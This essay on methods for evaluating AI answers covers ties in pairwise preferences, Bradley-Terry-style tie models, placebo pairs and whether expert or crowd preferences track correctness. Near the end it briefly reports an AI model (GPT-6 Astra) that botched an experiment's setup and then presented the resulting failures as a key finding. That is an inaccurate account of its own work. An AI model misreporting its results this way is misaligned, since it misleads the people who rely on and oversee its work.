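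Preferences among three or more systems can also form a cycle. Suppose one expert ranks the systems A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each expert is consistent, but the panel has no favourite. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three systems the same strength, as if the experts couldn't tell them apart. Mean ratings never form a cycle, though here their order would depend on how far apart each expert rated the systems.

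Finally, a win difference depends on which systems the researchers include. In the clinical study, Claude and Gemini came out near zero for accuracy because they lost to OpenEvidence and beat GPT-5.5. By a rough calculation from the published results, both would have had a win difference of about −10 points without GPT-5.5, even with the same answers. Win differences from two studies with different opponents are therefore not comparable. Mean ratings are less affected, though an evaluator may still rate an answer more harshly after reading an excellent one.

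### When to collect both

Ratings and choices can favour different systems. In *Four general-purpose large language models*, three surgeons judged four models' answers to 20 questions about knee replacement. Gemini 2.5 had the highest mean rating, 4.77 out of 5 against 4.72 for Claude 4. But when the surgeons picked the best answer to each question, they chose Claude most often, 46.7% of the time. A difference of a few hundredths of a point near the top of a scale is a poor guide to which answer an expert would choose. Because the surgeons picked only the best answer, however, their choices don't show how a model's answers compared when they weren't the favourite.

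A study should collect both preferences and ratings when its readers need to know which system is better and whether it is good enough to use. For long technical answers, collecting both adds little time because evaluators spend most of their time reading. An expert who has read two answers closely can give a graded preference and then rate each answer in another minute or so. If the study covers several aspects, it should also ask for an overall preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend this because averaging the aspects assumes they all matter equally.

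The researchers should decide beforehand which measure will settle the comparison, since otherwise they could report whichever one favours their own system. They also should not treat agreement between the two measures as independent confirmation, because an expert who has just preferred A is unlikely to then rate B higher. Testing whether the two methods agree requires separate judgements, as in JudgmentBench, where no lawyer used both methods on the same task.

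If there is time for only one method, the choice depends on the decision the study will inform. A team picking between two competent systems should ask for graded preferences, which can separate answers that would both get a 4. A hospital deciding whether to use a system at all needs ratings, or preferably a count of serious errors, because evaluators can prefer a system in every comparison even though it is unsafe.

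## Whether to allow ties, and how to count them

In the worked example, 11 of the 24 comparisons are ties, derived from equal ratings. Researchers who ask for pairwise preferences directly must decide whether to allow ties or use a *forced choice*, in which the evaluator must pick one answer. If they allow ties, they must also decide how to count them. System A's success rate in the worked example ranges from 46% to 92%, depending on the rule.

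### Forced choice or a "no preference" option

Companies that test foods face the same decision. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), an older edition of an industry standard, accepts tests with or without a "no preference" option. In a forced-choice test, people who have no preference are to pick a sample at random, and they may mention this in a comment.

The main argument for forced choice is that it records weak preferences. If ties are allowed, an expert who has read two long answers and finds one very slightly better may call it a tie to avoid thinking further, and the study loses that information. Forced choice also simplifies the analysis, because every comparison is a win or a loss. If there is no real preference, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

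How much forced choice helps depends on how experts choose when they would rather declare a tie. The sign test, which drops ties, is already significant with the three experts' 13 clear preferences (p ≈ 0.022). If the experts had to choose in all 24 comparisons and those 13 preferences stayed the same, the evidence for A would on average become stronger if A got more than about 65% of the 11 extra choices, and weaker otherwise. A would need at least 7 of the 11 for a significant result, which would happen only 27% of the time if the experts chose at random.

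If experts with no preference choose randomly, they add noise but favour neither system. A bigger worry is that they may instead pick the longer answer or the one in a more familiar style. Shuffling the order stops a habit of picking the left-hand answer from favouring one system, but it doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because a system's answers are just as long in either position.

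A "no preference" option lets evaluators report indifference instead of inventing a preference. For example, a company considering a cheaper system would want to know if experts usually can't choose between it and the current one. In the clinical study by Feng and colleagues, about 45% of accuracy comparisons between two models were ties, which a forced choice would have hidden.

### Four meanings of a tie

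An evaluator may declare a tie because both answers are good, because both are bad, because their different strengths and weaknesses balance, or because the evaluator is unable to judge.

If two systems tie because they are equally good, a buyer can take the cheaper one, but if they are equally bad, the buyer should take neither. Ratings can separate these cases. In the worked example, both ratings are 4 in ten of the 11 ties and 3 in the other.

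Equal overall ratings don't show whether two answers have different strengths. An expert could give a 4 both to a correct answer that cites no sources and to a well-sourced answer that contains a small error, but a reader who needs sources would clearly prefer the second. Asking about correctness and sourcing separately would show the difference.

An expert who cannot judge a comparison has given no evidence about the systems, so the researcher should treat that comparison as missing. If five of the 11 ties came from experts who didn't understand the question, A's win difference would be 9 out of 19, or 47%, instead of 9 out of 24, or 37.5%.

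But letting experts skip comparisons can bias the sample toward easier questions. In one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 15 researchers checked whether the sources cited in generated reports supported the reports' claims. They could skip material outside their expertise, but were asked to avoid this where possible because skipping would leave a sample of easier claims. Experts comparing technical answers might likewise skip the hardest questions, on which the systems may differ most. If another expert is available, it is better to pass the comparison on than to drop it.

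### Preferences between identical samples

Research on food suggests that people underuse a tie option, contrary to the argument for forced choice that evaluators will overuse it. Sensory scientists test this with a *placebo pair*, two samples of the same product presented as if they might differ. Any preference people report between the samples does not reflect a difference between the products.

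Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers placebo pairs, which are pairs of identical samples, under various conditions. When the samples were potato chips and the response sheet had one "no preference" option, about 30% chose it, wherever it appeared on the sheet. The other 70% said they preferred one of the samples. An earlier study had found that 40% chose one sample, 40% chose the other and 20% chose neither, but Jeon and colleagues did not always find the same split. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than American consumers.

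Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave consumers pairs of chips, orange juices and cookies. Some pairs contained different products, and others, the placebo pairs, contained identical ones. Most consumers reported false preferences between identical products. Rating scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than a direct question, and a six-point scale produced the fewest because it had fewer categories than the nine-point scale. The number of ties derived from ratings therefore depends partly on the length of the scale.

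Small real differences don't seem to make people much more willing to say they have no preference. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) gave 100 consumers one placebo pair and one pair of slightly different products, such as drinks with 7% and 8% sugar. They also tried two designs that presented three or four samples at a time. Fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference" in any design.

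Part of the explanation may be that the question "which do you prefer?" suggests there is something to prefer. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues, 2014) changed the instructions and questions to reverse that suggestion. Normally, only about 20% to 35% of consumers report no preference between identical samples. With the new wording, 80% to 90% reported none.

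I would not expect 70% of experts to invent preferences between technical answers, because their task differs from that of consumers tasting snacks. Two chips from the same bag are never quite identical, and an expert can reread an answer and check it. But two long answers always differ in some way, so an expert who feels obliged to choose can easily find a reason. A simple way to reduce this pressure is to tell experts that some pairs may be equally good and that a tie is a useful response.

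Giving each of the four meanings of a tie its own button might increase the number of ties between technical answers. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" in sensory tests, the share of people choosing one of them rose to as much as 60%. It is probably safer to offer one tie option and ask for the reason afterwards, with a separate way to skip a comparison.

### Testing results against a placebo pair

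People report preferences even between identical samples, so a low tie rate does not show that two products differ. In 2012 Daniel and John Ennis proposed using responses to a placebo pair, in which both samples are identical, as a baseline they called an *identicality norm*. The researcher then tests whether responses to the real pair differ from this norm.

Suppose 100 people judge a placebo pair and another 100 judge the real pair:

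| | Prefer the first product | No preference | Prefer the second product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pair | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Real pair | 50 | 25 | 25 |

A chi-squared test measures how far the counts are from those expected if both groups had the same underlying preferences. An ordinary chi-squared test comparing the two rows gives p ≈ 0.09. Treating the placebo percentages as exactly known gives p ≈ 0.006, but this ignores their sampling error, and they come from only 100 people.

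The same problem affects the test that Ennis and Ennis proposed. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) found that the test produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They compared five chi-squared tests in simulations and identified two that performed well and had high power at typical sample sizes.

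A placebo baseline can also reveal a divided audience. If 45 people had preferred each product in the real pair and 10 had no preference, a test of wins against losses would find no difference between them. But 30 people had no preference in the placebo pair, significantly more than 10 (p ≈ 0.002). This would suggest that people do distinguish the products but disagree about which is better. With technical answers, this could happen if beginners liked one system and specialists liked the other.

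### Near-identical answers as a check on evaluators

A study of generated answers can include its own placebo pairs, though identical texts would be too obvious. The researcher can instead reword an answer without changing its content or length. An expert who reports a strong preference between the two versions is responding to style or guessing. The researcher can also have one system answer the same question twice. One of those answers may really be better, so a preference between them is not necessarily false. But if the researcher randomly labels the two answers X and Y for each question, neither label should win more often in the long run. The tie rate for these pairs shows how often experts declare ties when the systems are equal.

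A small panel can't estimate that rate precisely. If the true rate is 30%, it takes about 80 independent judgements to estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way. Three experts who each judge two placebo pairs provide six judgements. These can still reveal a serious problem, such as every expert reporting a strong preference for the longer of two equivalent answers.

Researchers could also use placebo pairs to exclude unreliable evaluators. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes this use in food research and warns that it greatly reduces the sample. With three experts, excluding evaluators could easily leave one or none. It seems better to use the placebo pairs in a practice round, discuss the results with the experts and improve the instructions before the real comparisons.

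Showing three answers, two of them nearly the same, would combine the real and placebo comparisons in one task, but it could bias evaluators against the third answer. In *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) tested this kind of design on 256 consumers with orange juices that were hard to tell apart. The consumers tended to prefer the two matching samples over the odd one out. The same bias could affect any study that shows three answers at once if two of them come from closely related systems.

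### Five ways to count the worked example

System A has 11 wins, 2 losses and 11 ties. Common counting rules give these results:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins as a share of all comparisons | 45.8% | 8.3% |
| Wins with ties dropped | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Wins with half credit for ties | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| "At least as good" (wins plus ties) | 91.7% | 54.2% |
| Win difference | 37.5% | −37.5% |

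All five put A ahead, but a reader's impression of the gap could depend heavily on which one they saw. Under the "at least as good" rule, even B succeeds in more than half of the comparisons, although it won 2 and lost 11.

Dropping ties is reasonable if the question is which system wins when an expert has a preference, but the resulting win rate doesn't measure how often experts have one. A system with 11 wins, 2 losses and 987 ties would also have a win rate of 84.6%, although experts would almost never prefer one system to the other. Dropping ties also gives more weight to evaluators who declare fewer ties. In the worked example, Expert 3 made a third of the comparisons but expressed 7 of the 13 preferences.

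Half credit and the win difference contain the same information, because half credit is always (1 + win difference) / 2. Chatbot Arena has used half credit, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Both measures are the same for a study with 24 ties as for one in which each system won 12 times, so a report should also give the share of ties. Printing the numbers of wins, losses and ties takes one line and lets readers apply any rule.

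The treatment of ties affects significance tests too. ASTM notes that researchers typically split "no preference" responses between the products in some way, and advises them always to report the percentage. Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, explains that such redistribution makes a binomial analysis possible but relies on assumptions. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham compare several ways of handling these responses. They recommend keeping "no preference" as a third outcome and testing

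z = (a − b) / √((a + b) / (n − 1)),

where a and b are the shares of all n responses that favour each product. Applied to the worked example, the methods give:

| Treatment of the 11 ties | Result for A against B | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as a third outcome | 11 to 2, with 11 ties | 2.44 | 0.015 |
| Drop | 11 to 2 | 2.50 | 0.013 |
| Split evenly | 16.5 to 7.5 | 1.84 | 0.066 |
| Split in proportion to wins | 20.3 to 3.7 | 3.39 | 0.0007 |

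These p-values again assume independence and come from an approximation that is rough for so few comparisons, but the differences between them are still informative. Baumgardner and Tatham call it "especially dangerous" to split ties in proportion to wins, which here adds 11 preferences that nobody expressed and makes the evidence look much stronger.

Splitting ties evenly has the opposite effect. Half credit is a fair summary of the result, but the test is wrong to treat 16.5 wins as the outcome of 24 coin tosses, because a tie always contributes exactly half a point and adds none of a coin toss's random variation. The 95% confidence interval for A's half-credit score, using a standard error that allows for this, runs from about 56% to 82% and excludes 50%.

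### Modelling ties with Davidson and Rao-Kupper

Instead of dropping or splitting ties, researchers can use one of two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out both. In the *Davidson model*, from 1970,

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ + ν√(pᵢpⱼ)),

P(tie) = ν√(pᵢpⱼ) / (pᵢ + pⱼ + ν√(pᵢpⱼ)),

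where pᵢ and pⱼ are the systems' strengths and ν controls how common ties are. In the *Rao-Kupper model*, from 1967,

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + νpⱼ),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)pᵢpⱼ / ((pᵢ + νpⱼ)(νpᵢ + pⱼ)).

Without ties, both reduce to Bradley-Terry, which happens when ν is 0 in the Davidson model and 1 in the Rao-Kupper model.

Under the Davidson model, A's strength in the worked example is 5.5 times B's. The two win probabilities have the same denominator, so the strength ratio equals the ratio of wins to losses, 11 / 2. The ties affect only ν, which is about 2.35.

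The Rao-Kupper model needs a little more algebra. Let r be the ratio of A's strength to B's. A won 11 of 24 comparisons and B won 2, so

r / (r + ν) = 11/24 and 1 / (1 + νr) = 2/24.

The first equation gives ν = 13r/11 and the second gives νr = 11. Together they give r = 11/√13, or about 3.05, with ν about 3.61.

The ratios differ because the models are based on different assumptions about ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Rao and Kupper assumed a judge cannot perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of strengths even when ties are possible. He also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win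 probabilities.

If the experts had to choose, A would win about 18 of the 24 comparisons and B about 6 under the Rao-Kupper model, which gives a strength ratio of 3.05. The model's tie threshold turns 7 of A's 18 wins and 4 of B's 6 into ties. B loses a larger share because its wins are mostly narrow, so the remaining 11 to 2 exaggerates A's advantage. In the Davidson model, removing the tie option leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged, so A would win about 20 of the 24.

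If the experts had to choose, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A would win about 64% of the former ties, while the Davidson model predicts 85%. Half credit gives A 50%. The worked example cannot show which model is right, because each has two adjustable parameters and fits the 11 wins, 2 losses and 11 ties exactly. A researcher could find out by asking the experts after each tie which answer they leaned towards. The Rao-Kupper model seems more plausible for ties that come from equal ratings, since these often hide small differences. It is less plausible when an expert declares a tie because the answers are good in different ways.

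Researchers comparing many systems can check how well the two tie models fit. When Ameli and colleagues applied them to Chatbot Arena votes, both had errors above 10% on ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of systems, instead of using a single ν for all pairs, reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. A small study does not have enough data to estimate so many tie parameters.

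### What draws mean in model arenas

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models both assume that ties are more common between systems of similar strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely ties relate to model ratings in three sets of Chatbot Arena votes. The largest had 106,000 comparisons of text-only models, and the others covered search systems and models that process images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the comparisons were ties.

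Many arenas update ratings as chess federations do. The winner gains points and the loser loses some. After a draw, the two ratings move closer together, on the assumption that a draw shows the players are equally strong. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each outcome, including draws, from the ratings at that time. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws.

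Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on which of four rating systems was used. With Elo, the chess rating system, accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. The gains are small, but notable because they came from discarding a third of the data. Discarding the same number of votes at random did not improve predictions.

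Tang and colleagues also had a language model score 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. The easiest questions were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw as other questions, and the most objective were 1.35 times as likely. Draws were hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. This may be one reason statistical models with a single tie parameter fit Chatbot Arena votes badly.

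A tie on a question that any competent system can answer provides little evidence about which system is stronger. If a small study produces many ties, its questions may be too easy. Harder questions might fix that, but adding experts won't. Tang and colleagues' result concerns how to update ratings, though, and does not justify leaving ties out of a report. If users mostly ask easy questions, a buyer needs to know that the tie rate is high. Tang and colleagues' study also has only one category of draw, so it cannot show whether a tie between two good answers should count the same as a tie between two bad ones.

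### Scoring rules behind two headline results

Some prominent evaluations count a tie as a success for the AI system. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work by AI models with work by human experts, without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, and the paper described models as approaching parity with experts.

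When a tie counts as a win for both sides, two equally good competitors each score above 50%. If professionals call 20% of comparisons ties, for example, each scores 60%. In *GDPval*, the human's work won 52.4% of comparisons, however many of the rest were ties. If 10% of all comparisons had been ties, the model would have won 37.6% and had a win difference of about −15%.

Counting ties as successes still makes sense for some questions. An employer who wants to know whether AI could do a task only needs its work to be as good as a professional's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies this reasoning to *GDPval* tasks and credits the AI system with the full dollar value of a task when it ties. This is appropriate if the two pieces of work are equally good, but much less so if they are equally bad or the judge missed a difference. *Joules-to-GDP* uses a language model as the judge. In 23 of 32 comparisons,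 its verdict on whether the AI system lost matched that of human experts.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard for AI agents that attempt real freelance projects. A project counts as a success if evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

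At a score of 2.5%, the treatment of ties hardly mattered, since the agent was worse than the professional on at least 97% of projects under any rule. It matters more at 41.3%, because the score would be the same whether the agent was better than the professional on most of the projects counted in the score or only as good on all of them. Reporting "better" and "as good" separately becomes more useful as agents improve.

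### Ties and agreement between evaluators

Ties also affect how much evaluators appear to agree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, two experts judged each pair of reports and agreed 55.0% of the time, counting a tie from one expert and a choice from the other as a disagreement. The paper reports that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9%.

The 82.9% figure is too high for ordinary half credit. Even if one judgment was a tie and the other a choice in all the remaining 45% of cases, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit would give 82.9% if about 28% of all cases were of this kind, but the paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to tell whether full credit was used. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though many of the disagreements were probably between a tie and a choice.

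The study also needed a rule for ties in its automated scores. Two reports almost never get the same score, so without a rule, nearly every human tie would have counted as a disagreement with the automated judge. The researchers therefore treated scores as tied when they differed by less than a threshold, which they set so that the automated judge had about as many ties as the experts.

The rule for counting ties can greatly change the measured agreement between two evaluators, as Experts 1 and 2 in the worked example show. They gave the same verdict on four of the eight questions, and on the other four one declared a tie while the other had a preference. Their agreement is 50% if a tie against a preference counts as a disagreement, 75% if it gets half credit and 100% if it gets full credit. The three counts (four matching verdicts, four ties against a preference and no opposite preferences)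 show more clearly than any of these percentages that the two experts never preferred opposite answers.

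## Whether expert and crowd preferences track correctness

Evaluators who agree can still all be wrong. In the worked example, all three experts preferred A's answer to question 3. They would have voted the same way if that answer had contained an error none of them noticed.

An overall preference mostly measures which answer a reader would rather receive, which may not be the correct one. When both answers are correct, a reader has good reason to prefer the clearer one. When the clearer answer is wrong, the preference is a useful guide only if the reader knew about the error and judged it minor, as a programmer might with a well-explained answer whose code has an obvious typo. Preferences are most misleading when the reader didn't know about the error.

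Researchers disagree about whose preferences to collect. Some favor crowd workers, who are cheap, numerous and similar to the people who will read the answers. Others favor experts, arguing that only someone who knows the subject can spot a false statement in a fluent text. Both arguments have merit, but the argument for crowd workers is mainly about clarity and usefulness, while the argument for experts is about correctness.

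Adding evaluators makes a majority vote more likely to be correct only if each evaluator is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each crowd worker independently picks it 60% of the time. A majority of 25 workers then picks it about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the wrong answer is better written and each worker picks the correct one only 45% of the time, adding workers lowers the majority's accuracy, from about 31% with 25 workers to about 16% with 101.

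### Experts in seven fields

Most early studies of long generated answers used crowd workers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) instead hired 13 experts through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and judged 20 pairs of answers in that field, for a total of 260 judgements of 140 pairs.

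The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. Of the pairs, 75 contained a highly upvoted human answer and an answer from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, a 2022 version). The other 65 contained a highly upvoted human answer and a less popular one. The experts chose the better answer, noted whether the choice was difficult and explained their choice in a paragraph. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and were paid $3.25 per question.

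| Field | Experts | Pairs of model and human answers | Choices that favoured the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 53.3% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 65% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 90% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Computing | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| History | 3 | 15 | 24.4% |

Xu and colleagues report that experts slightly preferred the model's answers, choosing them 61.8% of the time on average, but the size of that preference depends largely on the averaging method. The 61.8% figure gives every field the same weight. Across all 145 judgements pooled together, experts preferred the model's answers in 78 (53.8%). The pooled share is lower because the three historians supplied 45 of the judgements and mostly preferred the human answers.

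The computing result is the most relevant to technical answers, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. One expert preferred the model's answer in six of ten pairs (95% confidence interval about 26% to 88%). A different expert or ten other questions could easily have reversed the result.

Xu and colleagues had no separate record of which answers were right, so none of these percentages measures correctness. They used the written explanations to find out how much correctness mattered to the experts.

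### The reasons that experts and crowd workers gave

Xu and colleagues compared their experts' explanations with those of the crowd workers who had evaluated WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI gave access to web searches in 2021. Those workers had also chosen between pairs of answers, judging overall quality, factuality and coherence. Only one worker judged each pair. The workers could consult documents WebGPT had retrieved, and they did not have to explain their choices.

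Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of each group's explanations for choosing between a model's answer and a human's. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowd workers. Crowd workers were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

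The difference in factuality is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001 on a chi-squared test), but the difference in completeness could be (p ≈ 0.12). If anything, both p-values are too low, because they were calculated as if the explanations were independent, but each expert wrote several.

The two groups also judged different questions and models. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality. But length can't explain why crowd workers cited conciseness more often, so the groups probably had different priorities.

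Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality, but their counts only show that experts paid more attention to it, not that they judged it more accurately. Their examples are more persuasive. One expert noticed that an answer wrongly credited blood thinners with breaking up clots. Another preferred an answer about baldness because it covered hormones and environment, but noted that both answers left out genetics. A crowd worker who checks an answer against a few retrieved documents could miss either problem if the documents don't mention it.

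### Programmers and ChatGPT's errors

To test whether preferences track correctness, researchers need to know which answers are wrong before they ask anyone to choose. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked the answers that the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They compared each answer, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answer and with documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

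Twelve programmers, eleven of them students and one a software engineer, then judged ChatGPT's answers alongside the human ones. Kabir and colleagues chose eight questions at random, and ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of them. The participants could run code and search the web but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

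Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. This is partly because ChatGPT was wrong on 62.5% of the questions, but if correctness had guided participants' choices, the figure should have been well below 62.5%. Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so they may have often misjudged it. The comparison is rough because each participant completed only about five questions, and the share of wrong answers they saw may have differed from 62.5%.

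*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) is a similar study with the opposite winner. Developers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the Stack Overflow answer in 203 of 300 judgements, but their preferences correlated at only 0.26 with their own ratings of whether ChatGPT's answer was correct. The paper's conclusion that developers did not base their preferences on correctness is too strong, because the correlation is weak but not zero. Still, a preference only loosely related to what the evaluator believes is correct must be a poor guide to what is correct.

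Missed errors distort a comparison most when evaluators miss a larger share of one system's errors than the other's. Suppose system X is wrong 20% of the time and system Y 10%. If evaluators miss 40% of each system's errors, X appears wrong 12% of the time and Y 6%, so Y still appears more accurate. But if X's answers are more persuasive, and evaluators miss 60% of its errors and only 20% of Y's, both systems appear wrong 8% of the time.

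### Length, fluency, formatting and citations

Experts are also subject to these effects. Xu and colleagues found that a rule of always picking the longer answer matched 68% of their experts' preferences, but only 52% to 57% of the WebGPT crowd workers' preferences. A model they trained on the crowd workers' preferences matched the experts' preferences 69% of the time, barely better than the rule.

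Experts may prefer longer answers because they value completeness, and complete answers tend to be longer. Or a long answer may look thorough even to an expert who hasn't checked it. The rule's success is consistent with either explanation. The lawyers in JudgmentBench and the physicians in the clinical study by Feng and colleagues also tended to prefer longer answers.

Length can also count against an answer. When WebGPT's crowd workers judged whether a human's or the model's answer was more coherent, they chose the shorter one 62% of the time. A study therefore can't correct for length by assuming people always favour longer answers.

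Fluent, confident writing has a similar effect. Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's answers were more formal and used more words associated with confidence, while the human answers more often warned of a solution's side effects. Seven of the 12 participants said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations convinced them. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Readers should want these qualities in an answer, so they are hard to discount when the answer is wrong.

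Headings, lists and highlighted code make an answer easier to follow whether or not it is correct. Five participants said that format or appearance affected their preferences, even though Kabir and colleagues had displayed all the answers in the same fonts and code style. Participants could still see how the text was arranged, such as an introduction followed by steps and a summary.

A citation can help an evaluator check a claim, but it can also make the claim look already checked. The factual errors that Kabir and colleagues found included links to pages that did not exist. An evaluator who sees such a link without opening it misses the error and may trust the answer more. Even genuine citations cover only part of an answer. Xu and colleagues point out that WebGPT's crowd workers generally judged factuality by whether the retrieved documents supported a statement, which left other statements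 unchecked.

### What a better study design can correct

Hiding the systems' names does less to prevent bias when the systems have recognisable styles. Participants in the Stack Overflow study correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mainly from its language, structure and length. Some of their preference for human answers could therefore reflect distrust of ChatGPT.

A researcher can check whether evaluators recognize the systems by asking them to guess which one wrote each answer, preferably after they have finished all the comparisons, because asking after each one encourages them to look for clues. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the report should say so.

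A uniform display removes differences in fonts, colours and layout, but not in length or phrasing. It takes so little effort that every study should use it. Researchers could also ask all the systems for answers of a similar length, but the study would then compare the systems under a restriction that users might not impose. Alternatively, they could keep the answers as users would see them and report results separately for comparisons in which a system's answer was longer or shorter, as Feng and colleagues did.

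Rating each aspect separately can show that an answer is pleasant to read but wrong. In the Stack Overflow study, human answers had a mean rating of 4.41 for correctness and ChatGPT's had 3.21, but the means for comprehensiveness were almost equal, at 3.89 for human answers and 3.98 for ChatGPT's. A single overall rating would have made this difference harder to see.

Asking evaluators about correctness does not help them detect errors. Someone who misses the mistake in a persuasive answer will probably rate it highly for correctness too. Asking evaluators to list the errors they found is more informative than a 1 to 5 rating, because another expert can check the list.

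Checking for errors takes time. Participants in the Stack Overflow study had 20 minutes in total and spent just over four minutes on each pair of answers. Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 hours labelling the 517 answers, or 25 minutes per answer, although they also labelled qualities other than correctness. The physicians in the clinical study took less time than either group. Correctness ratings from evaluators who had only a few minutes are best treated as first impressions.

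More time helps most when evaluators can test an answer, for instance by running the code, and less when the error is one they wouldn't think to look for. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and how often they missed errors, but with only 12 participants, they could easily have failed to detect one. Expertise also comes in degrees, and a good programmer may know little about a particular library.

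A researcher can include a few answers with known errors to measure how many the evaluators miss. The errors should resemble those the systems actually make, since evaluators may easily spot an absurd one. Even a few such answers can show that a panel is missing most of the errors, in which case its preferences are weak evidence of correctness.

### Whether the gap persists with current models

The systems in these studies date from 2021 to 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the 52% error rate can't be used to estimate how often a model from late 2026 gives wrong answers. The finding that people often prefer a well-written answer without noticing that it is wrong is more likely to hold for newer models.

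Few studies appear to directly compare how experts and lay readers judge the same technical answers from current models. In Abeysinghe and Circi's earlier chatbot study, the novice rated correctness on recall questions much higher than the expert did, but there was only one of each, so the gap could reflect the two individuals as much as their expertise. JudgmentBench and the clinical study are from 2026, but their evaluators were all professionals, so neither can show whether lay readers would have chosen differently.

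As models improve, lay preferences will probably conflict less often with expert judgements of correctness, because fewer comparisons will involve a serious error. But the remaining errors may be harder for non-experts to notice, since without obvious mistakes they have less reason to be suspicious. Lay preferences are probably adequate for comparing explanations of well-known material, but there is little basis for trusting them on specialised questions, where even experts need time to find a mistake.

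Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, reports an example of such an error in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who judged only the write-up might find it interesting and well argued, but a researcher who checked the setup would reject it.

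### Grading against an expert's standard of work

Epoch AI found such errors by grading the work against a fixed standard instead of asking people which of two pieces they preferred. The grader judges whether the work is good enough to accept from a competent professional.

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes two common ways to define that standard. One is to compare the AI system's work with a human professional's work on the same task, as the Remote Labor Index does with the files that freelancers delivered to their clients. The other is to write a *rubric*, a list of requirements that acceptable work must meet. The APEX-Agents benchmark uses rubrics for tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

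A human example is useful when quality is hard to describe in advance, as in graphic design, but the standard then depends on how good that professional's work was. A rubric makes the requirements explicit, so two graders can compare their marks item by item, but it covers only the problems its author anticipated.

Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether models could do its staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get and one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

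The leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing a person, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

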